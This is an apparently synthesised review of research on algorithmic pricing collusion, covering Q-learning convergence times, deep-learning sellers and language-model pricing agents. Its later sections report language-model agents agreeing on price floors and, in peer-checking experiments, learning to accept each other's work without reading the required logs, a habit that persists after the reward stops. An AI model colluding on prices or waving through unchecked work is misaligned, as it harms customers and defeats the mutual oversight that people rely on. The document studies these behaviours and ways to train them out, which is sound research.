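Take a walk of 20 steps in which every move goes forward with probability p and back with probability q = 1 − p. A walker pushed back at the starting point stays there. Let d₀ be the average number of moves needed to get from the start to step 1, d₁ the number from step 1 to step 2, and so on. From the start, only a forward move helps, so d₀ = 1/p. From step k, the walker makes one move. With probability q, that move goes back, and the walker must first regain step k and then try again:

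dₖ = 1 + q × (dₖ₋₁ + dₖ), which gives dₖ = 1/p + (q/p) × dₖ₋₁

With p = 0.6, the averages are 1.67, 2.78, 3.52 and so on, and they level off at 5. In general, dₖ = 5 × (1 − (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹). The 20 values add up to 100 − 10 × (1 − (2/3)²⁰), or 90.0 moves.

With p = 0.4, each average is 2.5 plus 1.5 times the previous one. The averages start at 2.5, 6.25 and 11.9, and the general formula is dₖ = 5 × (1.5ᵏ⁺¹ − 1). The last step alone takes 16,621 moves on average, and all 20 steps together take 15 × (1.5²⁰ − 1) − 100, or 49,764 moves. Doubling the walk to 40 steps raises the average total from 90 to 190 moves when p is 0.6, but from about 50,000 to 166 million when p is 0.4.

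### The estimated times

To estimate the walk's length and probabilities, Xu and Zhao simulated two sellers with 100 prices each and an exploration probability, ε, of one in ten billion. They could do this only because nothing random happens between experiments, so a formula can skip those periods. They ran 100 simulations for each combination of settings and measured time in units of 1/ε periods, the average gap between one seller's experiments. In these units, the times were almost the same when ε was one in 100,000.

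Letting both sellers explore at random has little effect on the typical time to reach the Nash state, but it makes extreme delays possible. When both explored, the median time across the settings was 1,700 units and the longest recorded time was 6.1 billion. In 7 percent of settings, the sellers did not reach the Nash state within the computing budget. When only one seller explored, the median was slightly longer, at 2,100 units, but the longest time was 140,000. At an exploration rate of one in 100,000, 1,700 units are 170 million periods, or more than 300 years if each period lasts a minute.

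The random walk closely reproduces the simulated times over many orders of magnitude. Its length depends on α(1 − δ), the pace at which a seller's estimate for its current price adjusts. Its probabilities depend on αδ, which determines how much the best price's value adds to the estimate for a price the seller tries as an experiment. The table applies the published relationships at a learning rate of 0.1, and its times are rough because the published coefficients are rounded.

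| Discount factor | Steps to the Nash state | Chance of a forward step per unit | Chance of a backward step per unit | Expected time in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 2,700 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 6.1% | 7.4% | 77,000 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 6.5% | 8.0% | 19 million |

A higher discount factor makes the walk longer and biases it backwards, and these two effects multiply. At 0.95, the value Calvano used, the walk would take far longer than any simulation. This estimate does not apply directly to Calvano's sellers, though, because they have memory and face a different kind of demand.

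Lowering the learning rate also lengthens the walk but makes forward steps more likely, so it can either lengthen or shorten the wait. At a discount factor of 0.75, the same relationships give a wait of about 580,000 units for a learning rate of 0.1, 12 million for 0.05, 210,000 for 0.02 and 330,000 for 0.01. The simulations show the same rise, fall and second rise. At discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, slower learning always meant a longer wait. A tester therefore cannot assume that the fastest learner will show its long-run behaviour first.

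Market rules can change how long learning agents take to reach an outcome without changing the outcome itself. In earlier simulations by Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), Q-learning bidders reached the competitive outcome in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, but kept bids low in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. Xu and Zhao find that both formats eventually lead to the same outcome, but that first-price auctions take vastly longer to reach it.

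Prices also depend on when sellers enter the market. In a model by Lambin (2024), a newcomer arrives after an established seller has finished exploring, so only the newcomer explores, and prices become competitive. A test that starts all sellers at the same time may therefore exaggerate how long memoryless sellers keep prices high.

### Lock-in when experimentation has a deadline

Chica and colleagues assume that sellers stop experimenting at a fixed deadline. Their sellers remember the previous period's prices and choose by softmax until the deadline, then always charge the price with the highest estimated value. The high price becomes permanent if two conditions hold for every seller at the deadline. First, the high price has the highest estimate, both after the previous period's actual prices and after a period in which everyone charged the high price. Second, after a period in which everyone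 charged the high price, no other price has an estimate above the value of charging the high price forever, which is 100 in the two-price market.

Both conditions can hold even when a price cut would be profitable, if the sellers have never tried one. The result also holds without the deadline if exploration fades fast enough, as it does in Calvano's simulations.

For sellers that start with tables full of zeros, the lower bound on the probability of lock-in is the chance that all of them charge the high price in every period before the deadline. Take two sellers in the two-price market with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a softmax temperature of 1 (a higher temperature makes choices more random). In periods 1 and 2, the relevant estimates are all zero, so each seller picks €3 with probability one half. From then on, the estimate for €3 in period t is 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ⁻²),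 and each seller picks €3 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−estimate / temperature))

This gives 73 percent in period 3, 88 percent in period 4 and 95 percent in period 5. The product over all periods and both sellers is about 2.2 percent, and it barely changes once the deadline is more than a dozen periods away. The same calculation for €2 gives about 0.7 percent. These calculations don't cover the remaining 97 percent of histories, many of which may also end in lock-in at one price or the other.

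The bound also shrinks quickly in less favourable settings. At a temperature of 10 and 99 periods of experimentation, it is about one in a billion. With two sellers and Calvano's 15 prices, it can never exceed 1 in 50,625, because the sellers' four choices in the first two periods are random.

Lock-in is consistent with the theorem about the Nash state because high prices in these two papers are permanent or temporary depending on whether experimentation ends. Memory does not explain the difference, because although the sellers here have memory, the history in the proof does not use it. Xu and Zhao also find that memoryless sellers can get stuck at any common price without exploration.

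### When the learning rate is very small

Taking the limits in a different order can also reverse the conclusion for memoryless sellers. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) let the learning rate approach zero while keeping the exploration rate fixed. Many small updates then average out, so smooth equations can replace the random process. In these equations, if exploration is rare enough, agents in some prisoner's dilemmas keep cycling between cooperation and defection.

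Xu and Zhao compared these predictions with simulations at ordinary learning rates. The predictions worked well for the original settings but less well for others. The equations imply that cooperation becomes more common as exploration becomes rarer, but in the simulations it became less common when the temptation to defect was moderate or large. This is probably because the equations give each learner the average update, so two learners with equal tables stay equal. In an actual run, one learner happens to explore first, and such accidents gradually separate the tables until both learners defect, a state they rarely leave. A proof that assumes very slow learning may therefore omit the event that ends cooperation.

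### What memory makes possible

When sellers have no memory, a seller can profit by cutting its price whenever both charge more than the competitive price. Sellers with memory can punish a cut, so high prices can be an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. At that equilibrium, even a seller with perfectly accurate estimates has no reason to change its price. The argument that memoryless sellers end up down at the Nash state therefore doesn't apply to sellers with memory.

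Several results show that learners can end up in such equilibria. Possnig (2023) studied a market where firms choose quantities using actor-critic learners, which adjust a strategy directly and use a second set of estimates to judge it. According to Chica and colleagues, these learners reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability if they can react to more than the last period's price. Bertrand and colleagues (2025) proved that two players who share one Q-table in a repeated prisoner's dilemma learn to cooperate if the starting values are optimistic enough. The players cooperate by repeating a choice that went well and changing one that went badly. Firms that learn separately do not share a table, so this result is further from a real market.

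Askenazi-Golan, Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove a learning version of the folk theorem, the classical result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. According to Xu and Zhao, the proof requires a small learning rate and suitable starting conditions. Here, memory makes the collusive outcome an equilibrium, and the small learning rate keeps chance from pushing away learners that start near it. A tester cannot tell from this result how often learners will start close enough.

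Wang and Wu use stochastic stability, as Xu and Zhao do, but reach a stronger conclusion. In their model, each firm calculates a nearly best response to its belief and plays it for a long period, called an epoch, before each test of that belief. A firm replaces a belief that fails the test and occasionally replaces one that passes.

Suppose a firm replaces a belief that has passed a test with probability 0.000001^(π/10), where π is the firm's expected profit per period in euros. A firm that expects €6 then replaces such a belief about once in 4,000 tests, while a firm that expects €10 does so once in a million. Because the firm with the lowest expected profit is the most likely to upset an arrangement, the equilibria that last are those that give the worst-off firm the most profit. With long enough memory, these equilibria are collusive.

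Wang and Wu's result differs from the theorem about the Nash state because memory adds collusive equilibria to the candidates, and exploration that declines with profit favours them over competitive ones. If their firms had no memory and the market had only one competitive equilibrium, the exploration rule could select only that equilibrium. Wang and Wu also prove that a longer memory never lowers the expected profit of the worst-off firm in the surviving equilibria, provided every firm uses the same exploration function. A firm with a longer memory can ignore its oldest observation, so every equilibrium that was available before remains available.

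This theorem gives no estimate of how long the process takes, but its assumptions suggest it is very slow. The firms must misjudge a belief much less often than they replace sound ones. In the example, that means fewer than one error in 10¹⁸ tests, and each epoch must be long enough to make errors that rare. The firms also know how profits depend on everyone's choices, which an ordinary Q-learner does not. The result is good evidence that learning need not end in competitive behaviour, but weak evidence about when a real pricing program would move beyond it.

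### What a plateau can prove

If the sellers in a test have stopped exploring and their estimates have settled, a price that has held for a very long time will continue as long as the market and the sellers stay the same. It will continue whether or not a seller could profit by cutting it, so extending the test adds no evidence.

If the sellers still explore, the number of experiments matters more than the number of periods, but even a large number may not be enough. In the 20-step walk with p = 0.4, a test of 10,000 moves has about an 82 percent chance of ending before the walker arrives. If the walker has not arrived by then, the expected remaining wait is still about 50,000 moves, because the walker spends most of its time near the start. Knowing how long such a plateau has lasted therefore barely helps predict how soon it will end.

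A plateau at the competitive price is more informative if the sellers have no memory and keep trying every price at a low, steady rate. In that case, only simultaneous experiments can disturb the plateau, and the sellers will spend most of their time there in the long run. For sellers with memory, the same plateau may be temporary, as it is for Wang and Wu's firms. A tester who does not know whether an agent can react to past prices should not treat a long competitive plateau as proof of safety.

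## Faster algorithms and sellers trained before release

Q-learners that store their estimates in a table learn slowly, partly because each experience updates only one of their 3,375 estimates. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that updating every estimate 20 times would take 67,500 periods even if a seller explored all the time, and collusive strategies only become profitable once exploration has faded. Firms can shorten the learning time by using an algorithm that learns more from each price or by training the algorithm in a simulation before release, and either choice changes what a short test can miss.

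### Learning about nearby prices

A table stores a separate estimate for each price, so what a seller learns at 1.78 doesn't change its estimate for 1.74. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, and adjusting one of the formula's parameters changes the estimates for many prices at once.

The simplest such formula is a straight line, a + b × x, where x is a price's position on Calvano's menu, from −1 at the lowest price (1.43) to 1 at the highest (1.97). If a is 5 and b is 0, the seller values every price at 5. Suppose it charges 1.97 and the result implies a value of 6, an error of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × error to a and 0.1 × error × x to b. The estimate for 1.97 rises to 5.2 and the one for 1.70 to 5.1, while the estimate for 1.43 stays at 5. A table would have changed only the estimate for 1.97.

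This only helps if the formula can take the right shape. A straight line cannot represent a best price in the middle of the menu. Jeschonneck's *Collusion among autonomous pricing algorithms utilizing function approximation methods* used linear approximation and found prices above the competitive level, but a rival could exploit the sellers in the short term by deviating. The price level also depended heavily on the estimation method.

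Neural networks can represent much more complicated shapes. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hettich, 2021) replaced the table with a network, a method known as deep Q-learning, and found that sellers colluded significantly faster. Collusion disappeared in large markets of up to ten firms. Frick thinks the speedup is still too small to make collusion plausible on a commercial timescale. Deep Q-learners also still have to choose from a fixed set of prices.

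### Soft actor-critic sellers

Frick used a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, in Calvano's market. Two sellers can charge any price between 1.43 and 1.97, and each sees both prices from the previous period. Each seller has a critic network that estimates how much a price is worth and an actor network that turns the previous prices into a probability distribution, from which the seller draws its next price. Training shifts the distribution towards prices with high estimates, while a constraint keeps the average randomness from falling below a minimum. A seller can therefore become predictable in familiar situations and keep experimenting in unfamiliar ones.

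Each seller also stores up to 100,000 past experiences and learns from 128 randomly drawn ones in every period. In a run of 50,000 periods, it uses each experience 128 times on average, whereas a Q-learner uses each only once. But the store keeps outdated experiences, so at the end of the run a fifth of the draws still come from the first 10,000 periods, when the rival priced differently.

The sellers maximise their long-run average profit and do not discount later profits. This avoids den Boer and colleagues' objection that collusive profits arrive too late to matter under the algorithm's own objective.

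Across 100 runs, profits first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed. After 10,000 periods, more than a year of hourly prices, the sellers were still charging close to the competitive price. In the last 5,000 periods, the profit gain averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 across runs. A test that stopped at 10,000 periods would have missed most of the increase.

Frick set the run length in advance at 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. A seller that must stay partly random never settles on one fixed price for each situation, so Calvano's convergence rule doesn't apply directly. Longer runs showed the same pattern. However, sellers that had learned to punish price cuts tended to forget this once all the experiences in their store were identical. Very stable collusion may therefore remove the memories that sustain it, and even a run of 50,000 periods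 could end during a temporary phase.

A profit gain of 0.30 is modest. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers choosing at random from Calvano's set of prices, which covers the same range, would reach 0.50. The case for collusion therefore depends on how the sellers react to a price cut.

### The 36 percent figure

To test those reactions, Frick repeated Calvano's forced-cut test with the networks frozen and the randomness removed. Testing both sellers in each of 100 runs gave 200 results. The price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of them (95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 43 percent).

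The paper's abstract reports this result as high prices being mutual best responses in 36 percent of simulations. That is a stronger claim, because it requires a price cut to be unprofitable for both sellers. With 72 unprofitable cuts out of 200, at most 36 of the 100 runs can meet that condition, and none would if the 72 cuts came from 72 different runs. The confidence interval also treats the two results from each run as independent. If the two always matched, the interval would widen to roughly 27 to 45 percent.

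The share of unprofitable cuts was even higher, at 41 percent, after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level. At such prices a seller has little to gain from a cut, even if its rival does not punish it. The share then fell to 29 percent at 30,000 periods before rising to 36 percent, though the confidence intervals for these two figures overlap. A tester should therefore look at prices too before treating the share as a measure of collusion.

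When a price cut was profitable, it usually added only hundredths of a percent to profit. Across all 200 results, the median gain was 0.003 percent, and three quarters of the gains were below about 0.017 percent. These figures are small partly because they average one period's gain over 100 periods. If both sellers charge 1.56, their profit gain is about 0.30. The best one-period cut, to 1.51, then raises profit by just under 1 percent in that period, or just under 0.01 percent over 100 periods, even if the rival never reacts. At a profit gain of 0.50, the 100-period figure is about 0.025 percent. Gains of the reported size would be expected even if rivals never punished a cut, so they are weak evidence that these sellers were close to a collusive equilibrium. A seller that could keep undercutting an unresponsive rival would earn the full one-period gain, about 1 percent or more, in every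 period.

The evidence is better for the sellers whose price cuts were unprofitable. Their rivals punished a cut for one period, and prices then climbed back gradually. When Frick repeated the cut for five periods, 83 percent of these cuts remained unprofitable. About 20 percent of the runs with profitable cuts also showed some punishment, but too little to deter the cut.

In one run that Frick examined closely, the sellers' strategies can settle at either the competitive price or a price far above it. Prices return to the higher level after a small cut but settle near the competitive price after a large one. The same frozen sellers could therefore pass or fail a test depending on the test's starting prices.

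### What the speed comparison assumes

Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another algorithm that adjusts a pricing strategy directly. PPO sellers reached high profits in about 5,000 periods, but they did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did. The table converts the three figures into calendar time.

| Algorithm | Periods | At one price an hour | At one price every 15 minutes | Typical profit gain |
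|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 850,000 | 97 years | 24 years | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 17 months | 0.30 |
| PPO | 5,000 | 7 months | 52 days | above 0.80 |

The periods measure different things. For the Q-learners, they run until strategies stop changing. For soft actor-critic, they are the chosen run length, and for PPO, they are the time needed to reach the high profits. PPO's prices are not collusive in the narrow sense, but customers would pay more and much sooner, and a test for punishment alone would miss this.

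All three algorithms faced the same simple market, with two equal sellers, predictable demand and no entry or exit. With three soft actor-critic sellers, the average profit gain fell to about 0.25. With four, punishment made a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods.

The main pattern held under substantial changes to the networks' settings, but the share of price cuts that were unprofitable varied. Frick chose the original settings through a random search, which is not included in the 50,000 periods. A firm that tuned its software on real customers would have to add the failed attempts to the waiting time, so firms have a good reason to tune and train in a simulation first.

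### New rivals after training

Training a seller before release helps it collude only if what it has learned works against the rivals it then meets. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this with Q-learners in a version of Calvano's market. They used eight cost levels between 1 and 1.7, ran training 250 times at each, and let sellers choose from 20 prices. Training took more than 2 million periods on average, and the average profit gain at each cost level was between 0.70 and 0.87. At the higher cost levels, choosing at random from the 20 prices would have earned less than competitive pricing, so the set of available prices alone cannot explain the high profits there.

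The researchers then paired sellers from runs that differed only in their random seeds. The sellers followed their learned strategies without exploring or learning further. Average profits dropped to about the competitive level and did not recover when the simulation continued.

The lack of a recovery is unsurprising when strategies are frozen. Two sellers with 20 prices each can be in only 400 situations, so their prices must start to repeat within 400 periods, and a longer test would show nothing new. A tester can find every possible outcome by starting the pair from each of the 400 situations.

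The two-price market described earlier shows how sellers that learned to collude in separate runs can fail to collude with each other. Seller A comes from a run in which both sellers learned to charge €3 if their last prices matched and €2 otherwise. Seller B comes from a run in which both learned to charge €3 only if both had just done so. Each pair stays at €3 in its own run, so the two price records look identical. The table shows what happens if A and B meet after a period in which both charged €2.

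| Period | Seller A | Seller B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €3 | €2 | €0 | €12 |
| 2 | €2 | €2 | €6 | €6 |
| 3 | €3 | €2 | €0 | €12 |
| 4 | €2 | €2 | €6 | €6 |

This cycle continues forever. The sellers' average profit is €6 a period, the competitive level, although B earns €9 and A only €3. Three of the four possible starting situations lead to the cycle. In the fourth, both sellers charged €3 in the period before they met, and they stay at €3. A test that starts from random prices can therefore miss high prices that would continue if the sellers entered a market where prices were already high.

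Eschenbaum and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in their sellers' learned strategies. Pairs that had settled on the same price punished price cuts in different ways, and some returned to high prices after any disturbance while others did not. The sellers had overfitted, meaning their strategies worked with their training partners but depended on details that other rivals did not share.

The breakdown was most complete when the two sellers' costs were the same or nearly the same. When the new rival had trained at a different cost level, the average profit gain fell by 72 percent, and the seller with the lower costs kept most of the remaining gain.

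Prices stayed high after a change of rival when the sellers could see only their own last price. In some of the settings with higher costs, profits were high during training and practically the same with a new rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion and warn that firms could make it more likely by coordinating the design of their algorithms. These prices are not collusive in the narrow sense, because a seller whose learning is frozen and who cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, but their persistence still makes them a concern for testers.

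### Recovery after a change of rival

The breakdown was temporary when Eschenbaum and colleagues let the sellers keep updating their tables, even without exploration. Profits were somewhat above the competitive level in the first 1,000 periods, and collusion returned to a fairly high level once the strategies settled again. Where the new rival had different costs, average profit gains after relearning ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. A tester who saw only the frozen sellers could have concluded that the collusion was gone.

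Sellers that no longer explore can still return to higher prices through the same kind of rebound that ends price wars between memoryless Q-learners. Their old estimates are too high for the new situation, so the estimate for a low price drops until it falls below the estimate for a higher price.

How soon this happens depends on the learning rate. Suppose two sellers in the two-price market are stuck at €2 and have a discount factor of 0.9. Their estimate for €2 falls from 100 to 80 in 14 periods at a learning rate of 0.5, but takes about 1,400 periods at a rate of 0.005. If their estimate for €3 is 80, they return to €3 about a hundred times sooner at the higher rate.

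*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) cites Calvano and colleagues and Eschenbaum and colleagues for the finding that collusion may fade when an algorithm faces a new rival and re-emerge after roughly 40,000 rounds. That is about 14 months if sellers set prices every 15 minutes, and more than four and a half years if they set them hourly. The number is best read as an order of magnitude. Eschenbaum and colleagues write only that recovery takes many iterations, and they think it is probably too slow for a real market.

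Luo and colleagues found in their own experiments that recovery can be much faster. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners, producing 1,000 strategies, and sorted these by how well they did with their training partners and against a rival that exploits them as much as possible. They then paired strategies from different runs for 10,000 rounds, about three months at one price every 15 minutes. The sellers kept learning, at rates of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. In the main tests, the researchers first rescaled the sellers' estimates so that the highest matched the value of continued collusion.

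The study also examined which type of strategy and learning rate a firm would choose if it expected its rival to choose well too. In one equilibrium with equal costs, both firms chose the fastest learning rate and strategies that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit. These sellers reached a profit gain of about 0.70 within the 10,000 rounds, even though they had not played each other before. In another equilibrium, firms mixed several options and the gain was about 0.50. Sellers that had trained together could exceed 0.80 with little or no further learning.

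Collusion was weaker when the researchers allowed lower starting estimates, and it did not persist when one seller had costs of 1 and the other 0.8. The seller with lower costs then did better with a strategy that had learned little collusion. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but their sellers used identical settings and had learned together. This suggests that testing matched sellers can overstate the risk in a market where firms have different costs and choose their software accordingly. However, Luo and colleagues assume that each firm knows its rival's costs, and their main comparison includes only ten options.

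A test result for a learning seller therefore applies to one algorithm, one way of training it and one set of rivals. If the seller will keep learning after release, a test with frozen strategies leaves out the learning that can restore collusion. A tester can pair the seller with sellers from separate training runs, leave learning on at the rate the firm will use, and continue the test after profits drop. Based on most of these experiments, prices would be low just after the change of rival, even for sellers that later return to collusion.

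The rematching experiments with continued learning described here used tabular algorithms, and a faster algorithm might return to collusion sooner. Frick leaves open whether a soft actor-critic seller that has already learned to collude can collude again with a newcomer after some further training.

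## Experiments with language-model agents

A Q-learner starts with no information about markets and has to learn by trial and error that high prices can be profitable. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about competition, cartels and price wars before it sets its first price. Sellers that run on such models can reach high prices within a few dozen periods. Language-model agents can still coordinate slowly, but in the best-documented case the coordination builds up through their memory of earlier episodes rather than through exploration.

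### High prices without exploration

Several later experiments build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). In that study, as Lee (2026) describes it in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, two sellers run by GPT-4, a 2023 model, competed in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each had a plain-English prompt to maximise its long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. The sellers could not communicate. Each saw a table of recent periods and its own short notes on its plans and insights, so all of its learning was in context.

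Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the sellers' plans often mentioned the risk of a price war. Harmless-looking changes to the prompt altered how far prices rose. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices stayed above the competitive level under all the wordings tested. A tester should still use the exact prompt that the firm will deploy, because a paraphrase could change the result.

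Lee's own experiment suggests one reason for the speed. Sellers run by a Gemini model opened at a price of 3.00 in all 220 cases, and sellers run by a Claude model opened at 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. Copies of one model can therefore charge the same high price in the first period without having learned anything about each other, which two Q-learners do only by chance.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a similar uniformity. Three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

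Anthropic counts both the price floors and the matched prices as collusion. The price floors are clear evidence, but the matched prices are weaker, because competition between sellers with equal costs can also lead to a single price. Uniform behaviour doesn't always help agents cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Even a very short test would have caught the price floors if it gave the agents the private channel.

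### Four models in one market

Lee put four sellers in Calvano's market. With four sellers, the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each seller received the history of the last 20 periods and its own latest plan and insight, each at most 40 words long. Lee tested eleven combinations of models, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods.

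The table gives averages for the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if the price changes by more than half a cent in at most five of those periods. The last column shows how well a run's profit gain in periods 51 to 100 predicts its rank among the 20 runs in periods 151 to 200. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Price | Settled runs (of 20) | Rank correlation, early to late |
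|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | 0.81 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.79 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.70 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.54 |
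| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.63 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.77 |

Most runs that settled did so within the first 30 periods, and the Claude markets settled within 10 to 15. In a 300-period pilot with four copies of one model, the results for periods 151 to 200 were almost the same as those for periods 251 to 300, so 200 periods were probably enough to test these markets without missing anything that 300 would have shown.

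Mixed markets are less predictable. With one seller of each model, the profit gain averaged 0.15 over the last 100 periods but only 0.02 over the last 50, so it must have been about 0.28 in periods 101 to 150. A test that stopped at period 150 would have recorded modest extra profits that later disappeared. Lee also did not stop runs early when prices looked stable, because the pilot had shown that this would cut off late changes more often for some models than for others.

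The profit gain is misleading for the GPT sellers. In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. A tester who looked only at profits would have classed these markets as competitive, although customers were paying more than a cartel would have charged. Some Gemini runs had the same problem. Lee writes that prices in four Gemini runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where sellers earn less than half the competitive profit. But Lee also reports that sellers in 18 of the 20 Gemini runs earned substantially more than the competitive profit, so at most two runs can have stayed at 3.00.

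Lee calls high profits "collusion" regardless of what sustains them. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices after about half of a rival's new undercuts, but later they did so after only about a fifth. A seller that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 raises its profit in that period from 0.20 to 0.34, so such weak retaliation would hardly deter undercutting. The high prices seem to last mainly because these sellers stop changing their prices, though Lee didn't test this by forcing price cuts.

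DeepSeek sellers persistently undercut their Gemini rivals, but this did not restore competition. They charged about six cents less and had a profit gain of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers, while the average price stayed at 1.82. When all four sellers were DeepSeek, the average price was 1.51. A firm that tested a DeepSeek seller only against copies of itself would therefore have underestimated the prices that seller might help sustain. Such tests can also overestimate prices, since the market with one seller of each model was much more competitive than the markets with four Gemini or four Claude sellers.

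*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that prices also depend on how a firm sets up its agent, ranging from the competitive level to near the monopoly level. Agents seemed to find it harder to coordinate when they received summaries of past prices and could see their rivals' prices. In several of the other markets, agents set high prices to encourage their rivals to raise theirs.

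### A habit that forms over several episodes

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, found coordination that takes longer to appear. Two agents interact over ten episodes. In each episode, both agents do their own tasks, such as checking a piece of code, and then judge whether the other did its task correctly. A rule lets an agent accept the other's work only after receiving the complete log of how it was done. These logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000 characters, so an agent that follows the rule must reject the work.

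The reward favors breaking the rule. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth about the other agent's work, whether or not the log has arrived. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, put the probability that the work is correct at about 0.87, so accepting unread work earns about 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns about 1.3. After each episode the agents learn whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private reflection that stays in its memory. An agent that follows the rule has only about a 0.2 percent chance of getting through three episodes without being told it was wrong.

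Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive when both agents accept without the log. This happened at least once in 93.6 percent of their runs, across ten models. They use the word more loosely than in the pricing examples, because accepting benefits each agent individually and neither needs the threat of retaliation to keep doing it. The outcome is still harmful because the two agents are supposed to check each other and no longer do.

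Luo, Fu and colleagues repeated the game with the model Qwen3.6-27B on ten sequences of tasks. They also trained a version of the model to resist the habit. The table shows how many of the ten pairs had both agents accept without the log.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
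| Trained model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A one-episode test would have found nothing. A three-episode test would have found joint acceptance in three of the ten pairs, and a six-episode test would have found it in all ten. Counting each agent's verdicts separately gives an earlier warning, because by the third episode more than half of the agents had accepted work without reading it.

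The private reflections can give a warning even sooner. When feedback marked a rejection as wrong, the agent concluded that it should relax the rule in 78 percent of cases. After such a reflection, it accepted without the log in the next episode 72 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent after other reflections. The researchers identified these reflections by keywords. The reflections predict the agent's next verdict well but may not cause it.

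A penalty for accepting faulty work may not be enough to prevent the habit. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and accepting faulty work costs an extra λ points. Accepting unread work then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting it earns 1 − 2p. Rejecting is better only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87 the extra penalty has to exceed about 11 points, and at p = 0.95 it has to exceed 36. Agents that are more reliable at their own tasks are therefore under stronger pressure to stop checking. But reliability alone doesn't determine how often agents accept jointly. On the same ten sequences, Claude Opus 4.6 did 91.5 percent of its tasks correctly and accepted jointly in 82 percent of episodes, while Gemma 4 31B did 86 percent correctly and accepted jointly in only 14 percent.

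Luo, Fu and colleagues trained agents by rewarding verdicts according to the evidence behind them. An agent lost a point for accepting work without reading the log, even if the work was correct, but lost nothing for rejecting work without reading it. After 192 training runs of six episodes each, joint acceptance fell from 65 percent of episodes to 1 percent, with no detectable loss in the quality of the agents' own work. The trained agents also mostly avoided accepting unread work in episodes seven to ten, beyond the length of their training runs. But a quarter of them accepted unread work at least once in the ten episodes, so it is unclear what they would do after fifty episodes.

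### What keeps the habit going

Once the habit has formed, it can outlast the reward that caused it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used the same game with code-checking tasks and only two rounds of messages. Cahyono saved each pair's history at its second joint acceptance, which took about six episodes on average for GPT-6-Luna, three for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and seven for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model had 15 histories, and Cahyono continued each one several times, changing one thing each time, so that every pair could be compared with itself.

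The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log, over four or five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
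| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

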